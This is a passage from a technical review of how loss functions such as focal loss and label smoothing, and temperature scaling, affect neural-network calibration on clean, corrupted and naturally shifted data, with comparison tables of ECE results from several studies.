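In 2020 Mukhoti and colleagues ran a much wider comparison. They trained four kinds of image network on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also trained two text classifiers, both of types older than today's language models. One sorted posts into 20 newsgroups, and the other labelled film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative.

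Their focal loss used the schedule from the previous section, with γ = 5 on badly fitted examples and γ = 3 on the rest, and their label smoothing used ε = 0.05. They fitted each temperature by trying values up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the lowest ECE on held-out data, because this gave stronger baselines than minimising cross-entropy. The table shows six of the eleven settings, with ECE before and after temperature scaling.

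| Setting | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Scheduled focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 7.81 → 4.01 | 4.5 → 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.05 → 4.43 | 11.02 → 5.89 | 8.56 → 4.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.41 → 1.09 | 2.09 → 2.09 | 1.87 → 1.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 → 5.48 | 15.23 → 6.51 | 1.76 → 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 → 2.39 | 4.79 → 2.54 | 6.92 → 2.19 |
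| SST | 7.37 → 2.62 | 4.84 → 4.11 | 9.19 → 1.83 |

Without temperature scaling, label smoothing had a higher ECE than temperature-scaled cross-entropy in all eleven settings, and focal loss did in eight. So even in the study that did most to promote focal loss for calibration, an engineer with a held-out set would usually have got a lower ECE from temperature-scaled cross-entropy than from either of the other losses without scaling.

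After scaling, label smoothing was worse than cross-entropy in all eleven settings and the focal schedule was better in all eleven, though by less than 0.1 points on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks. Focal loss with a constant γ of 3 was worse than scaled cross-entropy in three settings. The confidence intervals separated focal loss from the other methods more clearly before scaling than after it.

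With bins that each hold the same number of predictions, the schedule still beat scaled cross-entropy in ten settings, and its lead on CIFAR-10 grew. The scaled focal-loss networks also had a lower test cross-entropy in all nine image settings. On both text datasets their test cross-entropy was higher, at 0.94 against 0.88 on the newsgroups and 0.50 against 0.41 on SST, even though their ECE improved. Accuracy stayed within two points of that of the networks trained with cross-entropy in every setting.

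On SST, before temperature scaling, focal loss was worse calibrated than cross-entropy, with an ECE of 9.19 for the schedule and 16.05 for a constant γ of 3. Those networks were underconfident, and their best temperatures were 0.7 and 0.5. The two-label algebra predicts this, since undoing the effect of γ = 3 takes a temperature of about 0.27. The cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 1.8, and 1.8 × 0.27 is 0.49, close to the 0.5 that Mukhoti and colleagues found by search for γ = 3. A γ of 3 was too strong for a two-label task on which cross-entropy was only moderately overconfident.

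### Calibrated and calibratable

Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that researchers had been measuring the calibration error of these losses too early. If an engineer is going to fit a temperature anyway, the error that remains afterwards is what matters. They call a model "calibratable" if a correction after training can greatly reduce its error, however overconfident it was before.

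They trained a 32-layer image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and an eight-layer text network on 20 Newsgroups. They trained each combination five times. Besides label smoothing and focal loss, they tested a penalty on the size of the logits, but not the entropy penalty. For each loss and dataset, they tried several strengths and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data itself, so each loss has a lower ECE before recalibration than an engineer could count on in practice.

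| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before temperature scaling, both losses beat cross-entropy on every dataset. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lowest average in every row, except that it tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100 and lost to the logit penalty (2.71) on the newsgroups. Fitting the temperature on 1,000 held-out images instead of 5,000 did not remove cross-entropy's lead, so the baseline does not need much held-out data.

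Strong focal loss also lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the network with γ = 5 classified 60.36% of the images correctly, compared with 64.64% for cross-entropy. On the newsgroups, γ = 5 lowered accuracy from 72.85% to 59.17%, a loss that good calibration does not make up for. Label smoothing lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on every dataset.

### What a temperature cannot put back

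Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of information about which examples are hard. In an invented two-label example, cross-entropy leaves an easy picture with a logit gap of 12 and a hard one with a gap of 3. Both confidences are too high, but a temperature of 2.5 lowers them to 99% and 77%. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 pulls both gaps towards 2.9, where its training loss is lowest. If both gaps reach 2.9, both pictures have a confidence of 95%, and no temperature can separate them.

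To look for this in real networks, they recorded, for each training picture, the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. Networks tend to learn easy pictures first, so a late epoch marks a hard picture. With cross-entropy, the highest logits covered a wide range and partly separated early-learned from late-learned pictures. With label smoothing, the range was narrow and the groups overlapped.

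They also measured, after each epoch, the lowest ECE that any temperature could achieve on the test data. With label smoothing, this minimum rose as training went on, starting around the tenth epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and it rose earlier and more steeply for larger ε. With focal loss it did not rise, though it was high throughout when γ was large. The explanation therefore has better support for label smoothing than for focal loss. This fits the mathematics, since only label smoothing shrinks a gap that has grown too wide.

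In 2019, Müller and colleagues had already found a related loss of information in experiments on distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Label smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. The researchers concluded that label smoothing had erased the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. This is different from information about how hard an example is, but in both cases label smoothing removed differences between outputs that cross-entropy would have preserved.

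Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) found a similar ranking in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, which studies neural collapse, the tendency of a network late in training to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point in its last layer. They trained for 800 epochs on three image datasets without data augmentation, and label smoothing with ε = 0.05 produced a stronger collapse than cross-entropy. Scaled cross-entropy then had a lower ECE than label smoothing on all three datasets, with 1.41 against 1.89 on CIFAR-10, 5.56 against 6.52 on CIFAR-100 and 1.30 against 2.12 on STL-10, a small dataset with ten classes. Their explanation is that misclassified test images also land close to the centre of the wrong class, so the network is confident about its mistakes in a way that rescaling cannot fix. They support this by showing that collapse and calibration error rose together late in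 one CIFAR-10 run, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

### Inverse focal loss

If lowering confidence during training makes later correction harder, raising it might make correction easier. Wang and colleagues tried this by reversing the weighting in focal loss:

$$L = -(1+p)^{\bar\gamma}\log p,$$

where $p$ is again the probability of the correct label. For a single example, the gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by

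$$(1+p)^{\bar\gamma} + \bar\gamma\,p\,(1+p)^{\bar\gamma-1}\log p.$$

With $\bar\gamma$ = 3, this factor is about 0.5 at $p$ = 0.1 and 5.8 at $p$ = 0.9, whereas ordinary focal loss with γ = 3 has factors of 1.29 and 0.004 at the same points. Inverse focal loss therefore keeps widening the gap on examples the network already gets right.

As expected, before temperature scaling the networks were more overconfident than cross-entropy networks in most cases. After scaling, they had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on the newsgroups. With histogram binning (which gives each bin of predictions the accuracy measured on held-out data) instead of temperature scaling, there was no clear trend in $\bar\gamma$.

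The experiment shows that heavy overconfidence can be harmless on clean data if temperature scaling follows. Wang and colleagues left shifted data for future work.

### Why the results for focal loss differ

Mukhoti et al. and Wang et al. both found that label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy after scaling, but they disagree about focal loss. Both trained 110-layer networks on the two CIFAR datasets, so their figures can be compared. The table gives ECE after scaling. The rows for Wang et al. come from their more accurate networks, which they trained with smaller batches.

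| Dataset and study | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues | 4.43 | 4.12 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 1.61 | 1.81 |

With networks of the same depth, the disagreement is a third of a point or less in either direction. Training quality seems to explain part of what looked like a larger conflict. In their first runs, where the cross-entropy network reached only 63% accuracy on CIFAR-100, γ = 5 left an ECE of 3.13 after scaling, compared with 1.29 for cross-entropy. When they trained the networks better, to about 75% accuracy, the gap at the same γ shrank from 1.84 points to 0.20. On CIFAR-10 the gap stayed at about a third of a point.

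The choice of γ also affects the comparison after scaling. Wang and colleagues chose the γ that gave the best ECE before scaling and used the same γ afterwards. With γ = 1 throughout, scaled focal loss would have had a lower ECE than scaled cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (0.84 against 0.95) and the newsgroups (2.80 against 3.11), and a higher one on SVHN and CIFAR-100. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, except perhaps on CIFAR-100.

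Temperature fitting is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues searched in steps of 0.01, though they do not say which measure the search minimised. Mukhoti and colleagues used steps of 0.1, which are a larger fraction of the temperatures near 1 that focal-loss networks need than of a temperature near 2.3. The coarser steps should therefore have put focal loss at a disadvantage, if anything, but it still did better.

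The large gains from focal loss came from networks that Wang and colleagues did not train, such as a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, where cross-entropy still had an ECE of 5.48 after scaling. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture on the same dataset. Their cross-entropy network had 65% accuracy and an ECE of 3.73 before scaling, compared with 50% and 15.32 in the earlier study. After scaling, the ECE was 1.86 for cross-entropy and 1.74 for scheduled focal loss. Focal loss's lead after scaling shrank from 3.7 points to 0.1, mostly because the baseline was better.

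Their other results are mixed. Scheduled focal loss kept a clear lead after scaling on CIFAR-10, with 1.30 against 2.34 for a ResNet-50 and 1.21 against 2.51 for a ResNet-101. It did worse after scaling on a dataset of 200 bird species, where the classes are hard to tell apart (3.61 against 2.00), and on the newsgroups (4.10 against 3.01). On the birds it was also worse than cross-entropy before scaling, at 8.54 against 6.75. Unscaled focal loss was also worse than cross-entropy in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, with an ECE of 11.60 against 8.94 on the smaller of two networks.

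These results favour focal loss over an unscaled baseline on standard image benchmarks. They do not show that it generally beats a scaled baseline, because which of the two is better calibrated depends on the dataset and the quality of training. The baseline's training recipe can also matter more than the choice of loss.

### A ceiling in place of a constant pull

Liu and colleagues also proposed a repair for label smoothing. They measure the distance from a network's highest logit to each of the others, and show that the extra term in label smoothing is close to a penalty proportional to those distances. Such a penalty pulls every logit towards the highest one, even when the gaps are already small. Their version, margin-based label smoothing, applies the penalty only to distances above a margin $m$:

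$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr).$$

The experiments with the margin version of label smoothing used λ = 0.1 throughout and chose $m$ on held-out data, which gave 6 for CIFAR-10 and the newsgroups and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. With ten labels, a logit gap of 6 gives a confidence of about 0.98, close to the 0.955 at which ordinary smoothing with ε = 0.05 has its lowest training loss. The two methods therefore have similar confidence ceilings, but below the ceiling the margin version leaves cross-entropy's push toward higher confidence intact, while label smoothing weakens it.

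Before temperature scaling, margin-based label smoothing had an ECE of 1.16 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, compared with 2.79 for ordinary smoothing and 5.85 for cross-entropy. After scaling, its ECE was 1.72 on the bird dataset and 2.09 on the newsgroups dataset, lower than cross-entropy's 2.00 and 3.01. Ordinary smoothing was worse than cross-entropy on both, at 3.05 and 3.69. These figures suggest that ordinary smoothing harms calibration by constantly pulling the logits together, not by limiting the gaps between them, although they come from the paper that proposed the margin method.

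Liu and colleagues extend their argument to focal loss and the entropy penalty, which they treat as further approximations of the same pull. The extension is weaker than the result for label smoothing, since for focal loss it relies on the loose lower bound that Mukhoti and colleagues derived. Their figures for the entropy penalty suggest that it behaves differently. With β = 0.1, it changed the ECE from 3.73 to 4.00 on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-50, from 6.75 to 5.55 on the birds and from 22.75 to 22.97 on the newsgroups. This fits the algebra, which predicts almost no effect for so small a β. CIFAR-10 was an exception, where the penalty roughly halved the error with a ResNet-50 and equally filled bins, from 5.84 to 2.99, but barely helped with a ResNet-101. They left the entropy penalty out of their comparison after scaling, so the figures don't show whether it would beat a scaled baseline.

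### Sensitivity to the strength

How much a loss helps before scaling depends heavily on its strength. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet with different label smoothing strengths ε. The ECE was 3.73 with no smoothing, 3.17 at ε = 0.05, 6.53 at 0.1, 12.05 at 0.2 and 18.04 at 0.3. The common default of 0.1 therefore gave worse calibration than plain cross-entropy there. The difference was not visible from accuracy, which stayed between 65% and 66%.

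Focal loss can be just as sensitive to its strength, γ. On the film reviews in SST, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an ECE of 6.78 at γ = 1, 3.05 at γ = 2 and 16.05 at γ = 3. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 12.86, 8.61 and 5.13, so γ = 3 was the best of the three on CIFAR-100 and the worst on SST. After temperature scaling, the CIFAR-100 figures were 2.3, 2.24 and 1.97, and the choice of γ hardly mattered. Tuning γ also takes a new training run for each candidate value.

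Wang and colleagues trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the best strengths, ε and γ, fell as the training set grew and the network became more accurate. They conclude that these losses work by bringing a network's average confidence down to its accuracy on the whole dataset, without sorting reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Their reliability diagrams are consistent with this, since even after scaling, the smoothed networks remained overconfident on the predictions they were least sure of. If the best strength depends on accuracy, a value tuned on clean pictures will usually be too weak for pictures that the network often gets wrong.

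## Experiments on corrupted images and natural shifts

On corrupted and shifted images, networks trained with label smoothing, an entropy penalty or focal loss usually have lower calibration error than networks trained with plain cross-entropy. There is much less evidence that they improve on a temperature-scaled network. On corrupted ImageNet images, temperature-scaled cross-entropy is better calibrated than label smoothing. In a study of eight tasks with natural shifts, no loss is consistently better calibrated than the others once every network gets the same correction after training.

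### What corruption does to a temperature fitted on clean images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how well temperature scaling calibrates networks as images become more corrupted. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and fitted each temperature on clean held-out images. They then tested on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, covering 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They did not test any of the three losses, but their results provide a baseline for comparison.

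The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the 80 versions, in percentage points. Dropout here means averaging many predictions from one network while switching off random parts of it each time.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, unscaled | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 |
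| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE at every quartile on both datasets, but much of the error remained when the corruption was heavy. On ImageNet it removed 2.6 of 5.7 points at the lower quartile and 3.5 of 16.4 at the upper quartile. On CIFAR-10 it removed 61% of the error at the median but only 38% at the upper quartile. The median Brier score improved less, falling from 0.425 to 0.392 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.733 to 0.726 on ImageNet.

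Ensembles did best under heavy corruption, and most of their gain came from the first five networks. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better than ordinary ones, so the gain does not come from size alone. A likely reason is that separately trained networks disagree mostly on damaged pictures, so averaging them lowers confidence on those pictures in particular, which a single temperature cannot do.

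Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements and simulated shift by replacing some input categories with random ones. Scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 and slightly worsened the Brier score. A fitted temperature below 1 would have this effect.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on clean test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. This is a reason for caution about the three losses, because much of the evidence for them comes from clean test sets.

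### Label smoothing on ImageNet-C

The most direct test of label smoothing under corruption is in an appendix to the 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues. They trained EfficientNet-B4, a mid-sized convolutional network, on ImageNet with several amounts of smoothing, including none, and tested each version on the 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. They fitted the temperatures for temperature scaling on 10,000 clean ImageNet images and excluded the corrupted copies of those images from the test.

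Before temperature scaling, the best-calibrated networks were always trained with label smoothing, and the best amount of smoothing changed with the severity of the corruption. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly.

The first finding confirms that smoothing helps an engineer who will not recalibrate, but the engineer has to guess in advance how severe the corruption will be. The second shows that smoothing harms a scaled network on corrupted data too, as Wang and colleagues and others had measured on clean data. Minderer and colleagues conclude that smoothing shifts a network's average confidence much as a temperature does, but without fitting the shift to any data. If calibration is the goal, they recommend training without smoothing, then scaling.

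Label smoothing can also make a network look more robust than it is. Of the model families that Minderer and colleagues compared, only EfficientNet-NoisyStudent had been trained with label smoothing, and it was strongly underconfident on clean ImageNet. Before temperature scaling, its ECE could improve as corruption became more severe, because growing overconfidence cancelled its initial underconfidence. After scaling, its ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family. Minderer and colleagues suggest smoothing as the explanation but did not retrain that family without it.

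### Why no single strength suits every severity

The invented two-label network trained with cross-entropy needs a temperature of 1.56 to be calibrated on clean images, but that temperature leaves it 8 points overconfident on corrupted ones. For its confidence to match its accuracy on corrupted images, it needs a temperature of 2.35, which leaves it 7 points underconfident on clean ones.

The better temperature depends on the share of images that are corrupted. If one image in ten is corrupted, the overall ECE is about 0.8 with the lower temperature and about 6.7 with the higher one. The higher temperature gives a lower ECE only when nearly half of the images are corrupted.

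The strengths ε, β and γ have the same problem, because each has one value for the whole of training.

A network stays calibrated at every severity only if its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found that on ImageNet-C, ECE grew more slowly with severity for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which also has no convolutions, than for other families, both before and after scaling. In most families, larger networks also held up better than smaller ones at high severity. The pattern was similar on three natural test sets (ImageNet-v2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A), where no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than the models that led on clean ImageNet. Calibration under shift therefore seems to depend more on a network's design than on how much label smoothing it had.

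### Repeating the collection of a test set

Corruptions are artificial, but a shift also arises even when the procedure for collecting a test set is carefully repeated. Researchers built CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-v2 this way, and networks are less accurate on these sets than on the originals. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) tests all three losses on the new sets, using a 16-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. The table gives ECE in percentage points without temperature scaling.

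| Test set | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (original) | 4.80 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 3.48 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 11.28 | 6.84 | 10.16 | 10.51 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 16.32 | 11.26 | 15.60 | 14.61 |
| ImageNet (original) | 3.37 | 5.86 | 2.02 | 8.21 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 8.12 | 3.57 | 4.54 | 4.80 |

All three losses had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on all three new test sets. On the CIFAR sets, the entropy penalty and focal loss reduced ECE by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, so most of the calibration error remained.

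The ImageNet rows are more informative, because label smoothing and focal loss were worse calibrated than cross-entropy on the original test set and better on the new one. A general lowering of confidence would produce this result. If the cross-entropy network was overconfident on the original set and the other two were underconfident, smoothing moved the network from 3.37 points overconfident to 5.86 points underconfident, a drop in confidence of about 9.2 points relative to accuracy. The cross-entropy network was miscalibrated by 8.12 points on ImageNet-v2, so the same drop would leave the smoothed network about 1 point underconfident there. The drop for focal loss is 11.6 points, which would leave it about 3.5 points underconfident.

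The measured values were 3.57 and 4.80. They should be somewhat higher than the predictions, because ECE also counts errors that cancel in the average. The calculation assumes the signs of the calibration errors, which ECE values don't show, but it reproduces the reversal without assuming that either network learned anything about shifted images.

On CIFAR-10, the same calculation roughly fits focal loss and the entropy penalty, if both networks stayed overconfident on the original test set. It does not fit label smoothing, which lowered the ECE by 0.9 points on the original images and by 4.4 and 5.1 points on the new ones. The smoothed network was probably underconfident on some of the original images and overconfident on others, in which case its ECE is a poor guide to its average confidence.

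Singh and colleagues link the difference between the two datasets to overfitting. Their network trained with cross-entropy correctly classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 77.9% of the ImageNet ones, so there was less overconfidence to correct on ImageNet.

#### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned that these losses can make confidence worse at separating correct predictions from mistakes, which ECE does not measure. They quantified this separation as the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. On CIFAR-10.1 this was 86.2% for cross-entropy, 84.3% for the entropy penalty, 80.6% for focal loss and 77.4% for label smoothing. The differences were much smaller on ImageNet-v2, where the values ranged from 83.1% for focal loss to 85.3% for the entropy penalty, with cross-entropy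 at 85.0%.

This matters to anyone who uses a confidence cut-off to send doubtful cases to a person. At a cut-off that accepts the same share of correct answers, the smoothed CIFAR-10 network would tend to accept more mistakes than the unsmoothed one, even though its ECE is lower. As on clean data, temperature scaling can do little to fix this.

On ImageNet-v2, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy but a worse Brier score (51.2 against 49.6, in hundredths), partly because it was 1.35 points less accurate. Label smoothing and the entropy penalty had slightly better Brier scores than cross-entropy, at 48.9 and 48.8.

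Singh and colleagues did not compare these networks with a scaled baseline under shift, so their results cover only raw confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested focal loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but they used AUROC to measure how well unfamiliar inputs were detected, which does not show whether confidence matched accuracy.

### Eight tasks with natural shifts

The broadest evidence comes from the 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 image classifiers and tested them on shifts that could occur in deployment.

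| Dataset | Task | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 classes of living things | Subtypes of each class |
| Entity30 | 30 classes of objects and animals | Subtypes of each class |
| iCam | 182 classes in wildlife-camera pictures | Location and mix of classes |
| DomainNet | 345 classes of photographs | Clip art, paintings, sketches and other image types |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides, 2 classes | Hospital and staining |
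| CXR | Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | Scanner, patients and mix of classes |
| RETINA | Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | Equipment, country and mix of classes |
| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms, 4 grades | Scanner |

The experiments compared five training methods: cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with an entropy penalty. Of the 420 networks, 240 came from training six architectures from scratch on every dataset. The other 180 started from four or five foundation models, which are large networks that other groups had pretrained on huge image collections. These numbers allow only one training run per combination, so the results depend on averaging over architectures.

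For the strengths they fixed in advance, Roschewitz and colleagues used ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the values that gave the best average calibration on clean data across the eight datasets.

#### Without recalibration

Among the networks trained from scratch, those trained with label smoothing and an entropy penalty together had the lowest ECE on the shifted data for seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score for six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was about half that of networks trained with cross-entropy. Neither loss was as consistent alone. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was similar for all five training methods.

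The result is strong evidence that lowering confidence in training helps raw predictions under natural shift. The algebra may explain why label smoothing and the entropy penalty did better together. With 17 labels, as in Living17, and equally likely wrong labels, the training loss is lowest at a confidence of 95.3% with label smoothing alone, 99.9% with the entropy penalty alone and 91.2% with both. The entropy penalty has little effect at confidences close to 1 and more effect at the lower confidences that smoothing produces.

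If this is the explanation, the benefit comes from a lower ceiling on confidence, and label smoothing alone with ε of about 0.09 would give the same ceiling. The experiments used fixed strengths, so they cannot test this, and the combination may do more than a larger ε would.

The combination had a lower ECE than focal loss on at least seven of the eight datasets. Roschewitz and colleagues do not report that focal loss was consistently better or worse than cross-entropy, and their practical guidelines do not recommend it.

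#### With recalibration

Roschewitz and colleagues then applied several corrections to every network, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. After any of these corrections, none of the losses consistently beat cross-entropy on the shifted data. For nearly every correction, the losses did not differ significantly in a statistical test that ranks all the methods. They advise that an engineer who recalibrates afterwards does not need a special loss.

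Unscaled networks trained with the combination of losses did not differ significantly from networks given the strongest corrections in the study, which use some unrelated images as well as clean ones. This does not establish that the two are equal, because a test comparing many methods over 48 pairs of dataset and architecture can miss real differences. The result does suggest that the combination is a reasonable choice when there is no held-out data for fitting a correction.

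### Recalibrating with unrelated images

The strongest corrections rely on a set of pictures that have nothing to do with the task. For temperature scaling, Roschewitz and colleagues did the following:

1. They took the usual held-out set of clean, labelled images.
2. They added pictures from Textures, a public collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns, until these amounted to about a tenth of the size of the clean set.
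3. They gave each added picture a target that spreads the probability equally over all the classes, because none of the classes is right.
4. They fitted one temperature on the combined set by minimising cross-entropy.

Adding the unrelated pictures raises the fitted temperature, because a network often gives a texture a confident label and the target of equal probabilities penalises that confidence. In the invented two-label network, suppose that the unrelated pictures have a logit gap of 3, or 95% confidence. Adding one for every ten clean images raises the fitted temperature from 1.56 to 1.80.

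| Temperature | Fitted on | Clean confidence (accuracy 95%) | Corrupted confidence (accuracy 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 99% | 88% |
| 1.56 | Clean images | 95% | 78% |
| 1.80 | Clean and unrelated images | 93% | 75% |
| 2.35 | Corrupted images | 88% | 70% |

The unrelated images reduce the error on corrupted images from 8 points to 5, but increase it by 2 points on clean ones. The share of unrelated images is therefore another strength setting, which an engineer can change without retraining.

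Corrections that used the unrelated images gave the best calibration under shift on every dataset, by both ECE and Brier score, whichever loss the network was trained with. They worked for mammograms and tissue slides as well as for ordinary photographs, although the textures look more like photographs. The best share of unrelated images varied between datasets, but about 10% usually gave a good balance between clean and shifted data.

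Ordinary temperature scaling with the unrelated images did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which uses the same images but gives each input its own temperature according to the size of its logits. In principle, energy-based calibration could lower confidence on strange inputs without changing it on familiar ones, which a single temperature cannot do. Another method, which adjusts each input's temperature according to how far the input lies from the training data, helped on the mammograms, hurt on CameLyon with some of the corrections, and made little difference on many of the other datasets.

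### The cost on clean data

Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on clean data. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight datasets (Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR), most clearly for the corrections that used unrelated images. In networks that started from foundation models, combining label smoothing with an entropy penalty gave the best raw calibration under shift on six datasets, but worse calibration on clean data for about half of those six.

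The trade-off also explains how temperature scaling can cancel a loss's benefit. If a loss leaves a network underconfident on clean images, the temperature fitted to those images will be below 1. It will raise the network's confidence on all images, including the shifted ones where lower confidence was useful. Figures in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) fit this account, though they concern other losses, which include a measure of calibration in the training objective. With one of these, a 50-layer network had an ECE of 6.07 on clean CIFAR-10 and 6.47 on the corrupted version. Temperature scaling cut the clean figure to 1.21 but raised the corrupted one to 7.22. Before scaling, this network had the highest clean ECE and the lowest corrupted ECE of the three variants with published figures.

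Scaling does not always have that effect. It took another variant in the same comparison from 1.06 to 0.79 on clean images and from 8.12 to 7.11 on corrupted ones. After scaling, the three variants lay between 7.11 and 7.57 on corrupted images, so most of the earlier difference between them came from their average confidence.

Starting from a foundation model improved calibration under shift more reliably than the choice of loss did. In Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments, it gave substantially better calibration on shifted data than training from scratch, even when the network trained from scratch used energy-based calibration. They compared the same transformer architecture with and without pretraining, and attribute the gain to pretraining rather than network size. Minderer and colleagues had earlier found that a 300-fold increase in pretraining images barely changed the scaled ECE,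 but this does not contradict the result, since they varied the amount of pretraining and tested on clean images.

Ensembles of three networks were also better calibrated under shift than single networks, whatever the correction. Without scaling, ensembles trained with the combination of losses had better ECE and Brier scores under shift than cross-entropy ensembles on all eight datasets, though their ECE on clean data was worse on five. Adding unrelated images to the correction often made ensembles worse on both shifted and clean data, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the correction then lowers it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member of an ensemble before averaging. This gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the average, but often a higher one on clean data.

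## Experiments on recognising unfamiliar inputs

Focal loss usually makes a small image network better at telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, and label smoothing usually makes it worse. These results concern how the network ranks inputs by confidence, so they do not show whether its confidence matches its accuracy on perturbed inputs.

### Why lowering every confidence does not help

A simple detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the network's confidence falls below a cut-off. AUROC measures how well this works over all cut-offs. It is the share of familiar–unfamiliar pairs in which the network is more confident on the familiar input. Five invented scores from a two-label network show how AUROC differs from calibration.

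| Picture | Original confidence | After scaling, temperature 2 | After training with another loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Familiar, average | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Familiar, hard | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar, resembles a known class | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar, resembles neither class | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 83% | 83% | 67% |

With the original confidences, the familiar picture scores higher in five of the six pairs. The exception is the hard familiar picture at 0.80, which ranks below the unfamiliar one at 0.90. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers all five confidences but keeps their order, so the AUROC stays the same. A cut-off of 0.70 after scaling flags the same pictures as a cut-off of 0.85 before scaling.

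The other loss lowers the network's average confidence on the familiar pictures from 0.91 to 0.88. If the network gets 88% of such pictures right, its calibration has improved. But its average confidence on familiar pictures is now below its confidence on the unfamiliar one, 0.92, so it has become worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence then depends on several logit gaps. Suppose a ten-label network gives one picture a gap of 2 to a single rival label, with the other eight far behind, and another picture a gap of 6 to all nine wrong labels. Their confidences are 88% and 98%. At a temperature of 2, they become 73% and 69%, which reverses their order. Scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of a ten-label network, but engineers fit the temperature only on familiar images, so there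 is no reason to expect an improvement.

### Focal loss and label smoothing on CIFAR-10

In 2020 Mukhoti and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs with two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet and a Wide-ResNet, which has fewer layers with many more filters in each. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the CIFAR-10 test set with heavy Gaussian noise. Each input's score was the entropy of its predicted probabilities, so the detector flags inputs with spread-out predictions.

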